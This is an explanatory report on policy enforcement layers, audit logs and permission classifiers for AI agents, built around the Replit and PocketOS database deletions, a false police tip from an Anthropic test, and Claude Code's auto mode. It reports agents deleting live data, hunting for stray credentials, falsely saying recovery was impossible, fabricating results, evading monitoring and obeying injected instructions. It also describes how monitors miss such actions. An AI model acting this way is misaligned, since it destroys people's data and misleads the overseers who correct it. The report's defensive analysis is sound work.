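# When AI agents need policy enforcement layers and immutable audit logs, and how controls should scale with risk

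## What policy enforcement layers and audit logs do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and carries it out using software tools. The tools might search the web, run commands on a computer, change database records, send email or spend money. A policy enforcement layer is software outside the model that checks each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. An audit log records what the agent did, and on whose authority, so that people can examine it afterwards. Some logs are also protected against alteration. These controls require money and time, and the checks sometimes block useful work, so anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how much control it needs.

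The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, supplies its instructions and context and carries out its requests. One such request is a tool call, which names a tool and gives it arguments. Some calls also have a target, such as a web address or a file path (*One Policy, Four Interception Points*, 2026). Enforcement happens between the request and the action, where other software can intervene.

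Companies have let ordinary programs pay bills for decades with little use of policy enforcement layers or immutable audit logs. OpenAI's 2026 guide *Agent security in the enterprise* uses an unexpected subscription renewal to show how agents differ from employees and fixed programs. An employee recognises a new commitment and asks someone senior. A fixed program stops because the renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that the renewal helps with its task and try to pay.

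### One payment, step by step

Suppose a company has an agent that pays suppliers. After reading an invoice that came by email, the agent asks to call the "pay invoice" tool, with the supplier's name, a bank account, an invoice number and an amount of 4,800 dollars as the arguments. Without an enforcement layer, the harness would send this request straight to the payment system. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard through which agents find and call tools. Microsoft noted in April 2026, when it introduced its Agent Governance Toolkit, that the protocol has no built-in point for a policy check before a call runs, so the check has to be added separately.

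With a layer in place, the harness holds the call and sends a description of it to a policy decision point, a service that compares the call with the organisation's written rules. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) presents a design for securing agents on a platform that manages software across many machines. In that design, the description covers the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and the session. The arguments deserve the most attention. For example, a command that sets how many copies of a service should run is dangerous when the number is set to zero. Similarly, the company's agent is meant to pay invoices, so the rules need to check who gets the money and how much, not just the tool's name.

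A company's payment rules might require that the supplier be on an approved list and that the bank account match the one on file. They might also allow payments up to 1,000 dollars, require a person's approval for payments between 1,000 and 10,000, and deny anything larger. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a product called Oathpost that returns one of three results for each call: allow, deny or require approval. If the supplier and account match but the amount falls between the two limits, the result is "require approval" and the call waits until someone in accounts has reviewed it. OpenAI's workspace agents have similar controls. Actions that write or change data need human approval by default, and administrators can limit the values a call may contain.

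The layer also records each decision. Oathpost's record holds the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that links the record to the request. A less detailed log can look complete and still be useless. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database call but leaves out the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct what happened. A log that omits denied attempts has a similar problem. If the company's agent first tried to pay another account, was denied, and then tried again with the account on file, an auditor would want to see both calls.

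Even a complete log of decisions does not show which payments went through. The harness may never receive the decision, or the bank may reject the transfer, so Shaw warns auditors not to assume that a recorded call ran. When the decision point is down, a layer can either refuse the call (fail closed) or let it run (fail open). Oathpost fails open by default and leaves a marker in place of the missing decision, so a company that would rather pay late than pay unchecked has to change the setting.

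The rules above can also miss harm that comes from several permitted calls together. An agent could make five payments of 960 dollars, totaling 4,800, and each would be under the approval limit. Microsoft acknowledged in April 2026 that its toolkit judged calls one at a time and could not yet detect when a series of permitted calls was harmful as a whole. A limit on the daily total would catch the repeated payments, but it is harder to write rules for subtler sequences.

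### What can go wrong with the invoice

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

- **A mistake.** The agent misunderstands what its action will affect. Anthropic's example is an agent that takes a shared resource for a test one; the accounts agent might take the live payment system for a trial copy.
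- **Exceeding the task.** The agent understands the goal and goes further than the user would approve. Asked which invoices are due, it pays them. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials it could use.
- **Prompt injection.** Someone has hidden instructions in content that the agent reads. The invoice might contain a line, invisible to a human reader, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed.
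- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see misalignment in practice. But in September 2026 it reviewed incidents from cybersecurity exercises and judged Claude's actions in them misaligned, though narrow in scope, since the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given and never tried to conceal evidence. By the March definition, that looks closer to exceeding the task than to pursuing a private goal, so the categories clearly overlap in some cases.

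The cause of an agent's bad action hardly matters to a policy check. A rule that denies payments to unknown accounts denies them whether the model misread the invoice or was tricked by something in it. The cause matters more for the audit log. The case studies that Anthropic's alignment researchers published in summer 2026 include an agent altering records, and an agent that can write to its own log could alter that too.

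### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The company should probably tell the agent, in its written instructions, never to pay more than 1,000 dollars without asking. But the instruction alone is weaker than the software, because the model receives it as text in the same stream as the text of the invoice.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which intruders typed database commands into web forms. Engineers could fix the older attack because a database can handle commands separately from data. A language model only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text, so it has no such separation. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises developers to use safeguards that don't rely on a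 model to limit what the system can do. Anthropic's own documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*, similarly describes written project instructions as "context, not enforced configuration", whereas the client software enforces the rules in its settings file whatever the model decides.

In Microsoft's internal test of safety instructions alone, more than a quarter of 45 adversarial scenarios succeeded. Microsoft published that figure to introduce a product that addresses the problem, so it deserves some caution. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) planted a forged notice in an agent's memory, posing as an official order to delete files. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro issued the delete command every time. However, the system prompt did not forbid deletion, and two of the three models often deleted files even when the order claimed no authority.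 In a separate experiment on 15 models, with new attack wordings and a system prompt that prohibited deletion, the models issued the delete command in 1.76% of 7,500 trials.

The two experiments differ in more than the instruction, so the gap between their results does not measure the instruction's effect. A clear prohibition probably helps a good deal, and newer models may resist better than these did. But a prohibition cannot guarantee compliance, and an attacker who controls the wording can keep trying.

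### The reference monitor and least privilege

Putting the check outside the program it constrains is an old idea. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that a legitimate user might be malicious. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, it must check every attempt, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

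Anderson's report assessed a commercial operating system of the day against these requirements. The hardware partly met them by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But the machine suspended that check for most of the operating system's own work, including work it did for users. The operating system also had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

The requirements apply equally well to agent controls. If the accounts agent can also reach the bank through a web browser, it can make payments without going through the check on the "pay invoice" tool. An agent that can edit files on the machine where the rules are stored may be able to tamper with them. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, lets the agent propose calls but not change the policy or issue approvals. A rule-based check (fixed code or written rules that give the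 same answer to the same input) can be small enough to test thoroughly. A classifier check, in which a second AI model judges the call, cannot strictly meet that requirement, but it can take some context into account.

Rules lack context. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, as *Agenra* concedes. Leong tested an outside check on file deletions, and in 1,350 trials no file outside the permitted area was deleted. But when a party with valid permission requested deletions inside that area, they went ahead in 31 of 42 trials, because the check could not detect whether anyone wanted them. *Kairos* (2026) argues that authorisation often depends on intent that nobody can specify in advance, so a monitor limited to yes and no must either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. An inflated invoice from a real supplier, with the correct bank account, satisfies every rule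 the company wrote. The only remaining defence is the person who approves the payment, and people who approve many actions tend to stop examining them, which is known as approval fatigue.

Under least privilege, another principle from the 1970s, each program and user should have only the access that the task requires. An agent that cannot reach the payroll system cannot damage it by mistake or under an attacker's influence, and nobody has to predict which of those will happen. Security teams use the term "blast radius" for the harm that an agent could still do despite all enforced controls.

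### Four functions that vendors sell together

Microsoft's toolkit combines privilege levels, a policy check on every call, a log of calls and decisions, and cryptographic protection for that log. Other products offer similar bundles, but an organisation can want one of these four functions without the others.

Limiting access determines what an agent can reach, and checking actions determines whether a particular call within that reach should go ahead. A sandbox, for example, limits access by isolating the agent and restricting which files, networks and systems it can touch. Uchibeke (2026), writing for a vendor of action checks, notes in *Before the Tool Call* that a sandbox contains damage but does not stop an unauthorised action inside it. Recording actions prevents nothing by itself, but it lets someone find out later what happened.

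The last function is to make the record trustworthy, and it is the easiest one to buy unnecessarily. An immutable log is kept in storage that prevents anyone from changing or deleting entries for a set period. A tamper-evident log can be changed, but the changes can be detected, typically because each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one. If a company only wants to learn why its agent paid the wrong supplier, an ordinary log is enough. Protection becomes worthwhile when someone else, such as a customer, court or regulator, has reason to doubt the company's account.

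A log protected against tampering can still be incomplete. Shaw imagines an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries, including the record of the refund. The remaining entries still pass every test for tampering.

### Cheaper measures

Most organisations already have access to simpler controls, and an enforcement layer or a protected log has to beat these to be worth buying.

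| Measure | What it does about the invoice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The agent's login can pay approved suppliers from one account and do nothing else | A wrong payment to an approved supplier |
| Sandbox | Keeps the agent away from files and systems it does not need | The payment itself, since the agent must be able to reach the bank |
| Backups | Restore invoices or ledger entries that the agent has damaged | Money that has already left |
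| Spending cap | The bank refuses payments above a set total | Losses below the cap |
| Ordinary logs | Show what the agent paid and when | Prevention, and doubts about later edits |

All of these controls have drawbacks, and sandboxes in particular take upkeep. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Backups work very well for files, but they can't undo effects on outside parties, which *Kairos* points out are irreversible once the agent sends them. Ordinary logs can help catch attackers early. David C recommends recording tool calls partly for this reason, since attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones can give them away.

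Many deployments lack these basics. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which probes AI systems for weaknesses, assessed agents over six months in 2026 and repeatedly found missing access controls, no limits on outbound network traffic, and passwords or keys stored in plain text.

The cheap and expensive measures also overlap more than the table suggests. A spending cap at the bank is a small reference monitor because the bank applies it to every payment from the account, the agent cannot alter it, and it consists of a single rule. If paying bills is the only dangerous thing an agent can do, a low cap might provide most of the protection of an enforcement layer.

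## Deleted databases and a false police tip: what controls would have changed

Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 let us compare these low-effort measures with the ones that take more work. In two, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In the third, an agent that Anthropic was testing sent the police a false tip about a murder.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. He had spent nine days with the agent on a web app for a database of business contacts. The app, the database and the agent all ran on Replit, according to a university blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, and later found that it had erased the database. The lost data covered more than 1,200 executives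 and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

Fortune described the "code and action freeze" as a measure to prevent changes to production systems, the live systems users depend on. But the agent could still run the commands that deleted the data, so the freeze was probably an instruction rather than a technical restriction. The agent evidently had permission to write to the live database, though its exact credential and how long the deletion took remain unclear.

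The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. According to the software blogger Vanlightly, Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. The university post credits Replit with the recovery, and both accounts may be right, since rollback is a Replit feature. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as reversing database changes.

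So the agent's false statement may have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because it delayed a recovery that was possible all along. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists fabricated test results and fake data among the agent's reported actions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, refunded Lemkin and promised to isolate the agent from production systems, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs.

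### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a coding tool, deleted the company's production database and the backups attached to it. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

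The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the live system. According to a post on bubbles.town, it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway storage volume. It then searched for a token, a string that works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production storage and did not ask for confirmation.

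The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had production-level access, but nobody seems to have granted it on purpose. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* blamed PocketOS for letting the agent work with that access, while The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reported that the company had not realised what the token allowed.

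Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so the request that deleted the volume also deleted the backups. Accounts of the recovery differ. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions "significant data loss", whereas The Verge reported that PocketOS eventually got the data back. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reported that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion, that the business took 30 hours to restore, and that full reconstruction would take weeks. ChatAI is a weak source, but a recovery in stages would fit both other accounts.

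When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. The Verge advised readers to be skeptical of some of the details because they came from the chatbot. The Replit case supports that advice, since Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether the data still existed. A model asked to explain a deletion writes a plausible explanation that may not be accurate, so an investigator needs records from Cursor or Railway to establish what actually ran.

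### The Philadelphia tip, July 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a collection of examples in four categories. Its models had not always respected restrictions on what they could access or do on other organisations' websites. Some of those websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. Because the company published examples, outsiders cannot easily judge the total number of cases. Anthropic assessed the real-world impact as minimal and considered the cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

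The example that drew the most complaints came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved homicide, with a tip form. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a message claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account.

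Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to submit forms. The headline of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) implies that the model broke its instructions, and a false lead in a murder case could do damage. Anthropic's milder reading is that Claude appeared to be producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though the company said its view might change with further analysis.

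Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it nine days later, on 7 October, while a note on Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police then found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. "Minimal impact" is therefore a fair description, but only because a spam filter caught the tip. If it had reached a detective, the 72 days would have mattered much more. The department also objected to an AI system posing as a person with knowledge of a killing, which no measure of impact captures.

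Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. It is also moving internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment. It is changing its training too, but acknowledged that training alone is not yet sufficient.

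### Four controls, three incidents

The table shows what each control would probably have done. Nearly all of it is inferred from the accounts above. The exception is the enforcement layer in the police case, because Anthropic has since tested blocking software against its own incidents.

| Control | Replit | PocketOS | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower credential or sandbox | Prevents the loss | Prevents the loss | Prevents the tip, but ends testing on live sites |
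| Policy enforcement layer | Prevents the loss if it denies all writes during a freeze | Prevents the loss if it recognises the deletion request | Prevents the tip if a rule or classifier covers such forms |
| Ordinary log that someone reviews | Documents the deletion and might speed recovery | Documents the deletion | Shortens the 72-day delay |
| Tamper-evident log | Adds nothing to an ordinary log | Adds nothing to an ordinary log | Adds nothing to an ordinary log |

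**Narrower access.** Lemkin's agent needed a database to build against, but not the live one. If its login had worked only on a copy, it could have ignored the freeze without destroying anything of value. Replit promised roughly this separation afterwards. The drawback is that a person or other software has to move finished changes from the copy to the live system.

A sandbox that hid unrelated files would have kept PocketOS's agent from finding the token, and a token that could only manage domains would not have let the agent delete the database. PocketOS could have set up the sandbox itself, but it may not have been able to restrict the token, since a customer can only choose among the permissions that a provider offers.

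A backup stored elsewhere, under a different login, would have let PocketOS restore its database without Railway's help. It would not have stopped the deletion, and any customer data entered since the last backup would still have been missing.

The equivalent measure for the police tip is to take the agent off the live internet, as Anthropic has now done. An agent working on saved copies of web pages cannot send anything to the police. But saved copies respond less realistically than real sites, so Anthropic may learn less from its tests about how its models behave in use. A company whose agents book travel or order supplies could not use this measure, because those tasks require live sites.

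Some evidence suggests that isolation works when someone sets it up properly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's automated scans of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Among evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox software, the scans found none in which a model broke through the boundary to reach outside resources. They did find several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, none of which led to a compromise outside. The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September also began with a misconfiguration. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but they had real internet access. Isolation therefore depends on someone checking the sandbox's settings.

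A freeze is one of the easiest policies to enforce. While it lasts, an enforcement layer checks each command before it runs and blocks any that would change the database, without having to determine what the user wants or why the agent issued the command. Hard-coded rules on Replit's side would have been enough, provided the agent had no other route to the data.

PocketOS is a harder case because the result depends on where the check sits. If the agent sent its request through a general tool for running commands, as coding agents often do, a layer between the agent and that tool would have received a line of text and had to classify it as a command to delete a production volume. A layer at Railway would have received the deletion request itself, whichever agent or person sent it. A confirmation step there, or a one-day delay before deletion became final, would probably have saved the data.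 It would also have protected Railway's other customers from deleting data by mistake.

The police case shows that an enforcement layer can work perfectly and still let harm through. If Anthropic had turned its written prohibitions into fixed rules against logins, new accounts, personal data and purchases, the tip would have broken none of them, because the model left the name and contact fields empty. The only instruction that might apply is "nothing destructive", and fixed code cannot distinguish a false tip from a true one. A rule against submitting any form would have stopped the tip, but it would also have blocked a lot of harmless work, because many sites use forms for searches. A classifier might have flagged the submission of sample text to a murder inquiry.

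Anthropic's new tooling blocked all of the cases in the October report when the company tested it against them. The test doesn't show how many harmless actions the tooling would also block. Anthropic's engineers already knew the cases, and a check that stops known incidents may miss unfamiliar ones. For example, the classifier that Anthropic deployed after its July disclosures would probably have missed the false police tip. It checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, but Haiku 4.5 had internet access by design and was not trying to escape from anything. When the classifier does detect a problem, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

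**A log that someone reads** would not have prevented the damage at PocketOS, because no reviewer could have stepped in within nine seconds. It would have shown Crane which request caused the damage and which token the agent used, which would help prevent a repeat. A log might have helped slightly more at Replit. If the platform, rather than the agent, had produced a list of commands and saved states, Lemkin would have had a reason to doubt the claim that the data was gone.

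In the police case, Anthropic already had a log of the tip in its own test records but reviewed it late. A review the next morning would not have prevented the submission, but the company could have told the police within days, and they could have discarded the tip before anyone acted on it.

Reading every log promptly is difficult. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for models that had entered outside systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of model runs, and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access, including one with a fourth incident from January that wasn't discovered until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider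 search found nothing else of similar severity.

The company published these figures on 9 September, 19 days before it found the tip. If the July test was among the transcripts, the search either missed the tip or did not rank it as serious. Reviewers, like people who write rules, have to know what they are looking for. The fourth incident surfaced because staff assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that the earlier scan had not included some of them.

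**A tamper-evident log** would have added little in these cases, because nobody seems to have disputed the records. Replit's chief executive apologised for the deletion and Railway's helped to reverse another, so neither company was contesting the basic event. Crane disputed who was responsible, blaming Cursor, Railway and the industry's marketing of AI safety, but cryptographic proof that the agent sent the request would not settle who should have stopped it.

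In the police case, Anthropic's test logs and the police website's logs both recorded the submission. This was better than a tamper-evident log because the police copy would have exposed any change Anthropic made to its own. The one factual disagreement is whether notification came on 7 or 8 October. A log of the agent's actions would not cover that, because it concerns a conversation between two organisations.

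Anthropic selected the examples, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it left out worse ones. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who formerly led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification. A tamper-evident log could assure an outside reviewer that Anthropic had not edited the transcripts afterward, but the reviewer would need access to the logs to check whether Anthropic had searched them thoroughly and published everything it found.

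### What published incidents leave out

These cases are public because someone chose to publicize them. Lemkin posted about the deletion on social media, Crane's post drew 4.5 million views by ChatAI's count, and Anthropic issued a report. A company that restores a deleted table from last night's backup has little reason to tell anyone. Near misses that a control blocked are made public even less often, although Anthropic has described a few of its own. No one publishes the number of uneventful agent runs either, so these incidents don't show how often agents cause harm.

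The selection of cases also makes the controls look better than they are. Every published loss is a case in which some control was missing or failed, so it is easy to name one that would have helped. The thousands of runs in which the same control would only have interrupted someone go unreported.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, drawn from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170, and severely evaded monitoring in about as many. Some added code to a project's main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Unlike the incident reports, the study gives rates of bad behaviour, but it does not measure damage. An organisation estimating its losses would still need to know how often such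 behaviour causes damage.

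## Claude Code: from human approval to automated review

Anthropic has measured how well two controls work on Claude Code, its coding agent. In one, a person approves each action, and in the other, a classifier decides in the person's place. Claude Code writes and tests software, often on a programmer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing one or running almost any command. Between March and autumn 2026, Anthropic moved most of those decisions to a second AI model.

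The main reason for the shift to automated review was approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned of it and noted that constant requests also slowed programmers down. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the prompts. In May, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) added that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each one.

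### Four ways to run the agent

In Manual mode, Claude Code waits for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This lets a person judge every risky action, but it also means the user can't leave a long task running unattended.

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts by limiting what the agent can reach. Claude Code's sandbox, released in October 2025, uses operating system features to set two boundaries. Commands can change files only inside the folder where the agent is working, though they can still delete that folder, and they can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each destination. Both boundaries are needed because a hijacked agent with open network access could send out the keys that log a programmer in to other machines, and one with open file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.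 Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use.

Users can also turn the checks off with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions", which Anthropic recommends only in isolated environments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with this setting on. Others came close to turning the checks off by granting standing approvals. As of June 2026, 5% allowed any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which can do just as much damage.

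In auto mode, released in March 2026, a classifier reviews risky tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented this as a middle path between manually approving every action and checking none. Many users had already given up on approving actions one by one, so even a classifier that makes mistakes could leave them safer than before.

### Three tiers, sorted by reversibility and reach

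Each classifier check takes time and computing power, so auto mode does not check everything. It sorts actions into three tiers.

| Action | Check | Can the user undo it? | How far can it reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | None | There is nothing to undo | The user's machine |
| Editing files inside the project | None | Yes, through version control | The project |
| Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere | Classifier | Often not | Other systems and other people |

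Version control software stores earlier versions of a project's files, so a programmer can inspect an edit afterwards and reverse it. It can't undo a shell command that deletes a cloud database or publishes a password. The tiers therefore scale the control with risk, based on whether someone can undo the action and how far its effects can spread, which are both easy to judge in advance.

The sorting is rough because it goes by the type of action rather than its effect in each case. Reading a password file changes nothing, but the agent could later leak the passwords. Version control restores only what somebody has saved to it. Some project files, such as the settings that control what Claude Code may do, take effect as soon as another program opens them.

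Anthropic has patched several of these gaps. According to its documentation as of late November 2026, edits to a list of protected files go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them. Claude Code also asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project. If it recognises a command that would erase the home folder or the whole disk, it asks the user instead of leaving the decision to the classifier. If the user doesn't answer within two minutes, Claude Code treats that as a refusal, so the agent can carry on with other work overnight.

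### How the classifier decides

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to block when in doubt gives a one-word answer. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that look suspicious.

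In the March design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own explanations because an agent could argue that the user had "implicitly approved" something. It also removed the results of tool calls because they can contain an attacker's text. A separate program scans the results for prompt injection and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

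This makes the classifier harder to manipulate but hides useful information from it. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. When Anthropic included the missing material, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

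The classifier's instructions describe in ordinary prose what to block. The March version had more than twenty rules, covering actions such as mass deletion, sending data outside the company and disabling logs. One rule covers searching for stray credentials, which the PocketOS agent did before it deleted the database.

Users can lift most of the rules by giving specific consent. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history: "force-push this branch" authorises one, but "clean up the repo" does not. A few hard rules, including the one against leaking data, apply even with consent. A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

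When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless work. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted and somebody had refused or flagged the action. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

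The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. Adding the second stage cut these false positives to 0.4% but increased false negatives. The share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, and the share of leaks that got through rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

The 17% miss rate matters most for everyday use, but it comes from only about nine misses in a sample of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed, so it may leave out subtle ones.

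Whether a 0.4% false positive rate is low depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The classifier catches about 8 of them and lets 2 through. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. The user therefore gets about 48 blocks, and five out of six are false alarms. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of danger.

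| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic accepted the extra misses. In the middle row, the first stage alone would catch 9 dangerous actions and raise about 850 false alarms. The second stage removes about 800 of those false alarms but lets one more dangerous action through.

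Forty false alarms for eight catches would be too many if each one interrupted a person, who would soon go back to clicking "approve". In auto mode, a false alarm usually just makes the agent retry once. With so many false alarms, though, the number of blocks is poor evidence of safety. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, saw at least one block in about 10% of sessions, and Anthropic cites this as proof that the classifier is "doing real work". That may be true, but most of those blocks could equally be false alarms.

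Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through. In most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

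In March, Anthropic judged auto mode a big improvement for people who had skipped all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approved every action. It therefore matters how many people were reviewing actions that carefully.

### People against the classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

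The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers allowed. It missed only 6 that the testers blocked, and neither blocked the other 110. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would therefore have raised the total blocked from 937 to only 943.

People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is clearly part of the problem, but it can't be all of it, since even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Some may not have understood what the commands would do.

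This experiment is much better evidence than the approval rate, which had reached 97% by August. Nearly all commands are harmless, so a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they read some things closely. But they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

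The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic studied its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. However, they may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Programmers protecting their own work would probably do better than 13.6%, but they would have to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

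The August article also gives no false positive rate for the same sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, though that figure comes from different work and an earlier version.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

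Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and manual and auto mode sessions may be flagged for different reasons. For example, each mode could have 10 seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000. If the safety systems caught all 10 in each mode but flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions in total, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The same self-selection affects Anthropic's finding that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, since the keenest users may have switched first.

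### Danger is easier to recognise than permission

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, it missed 7% of those attacks, down from 12%.

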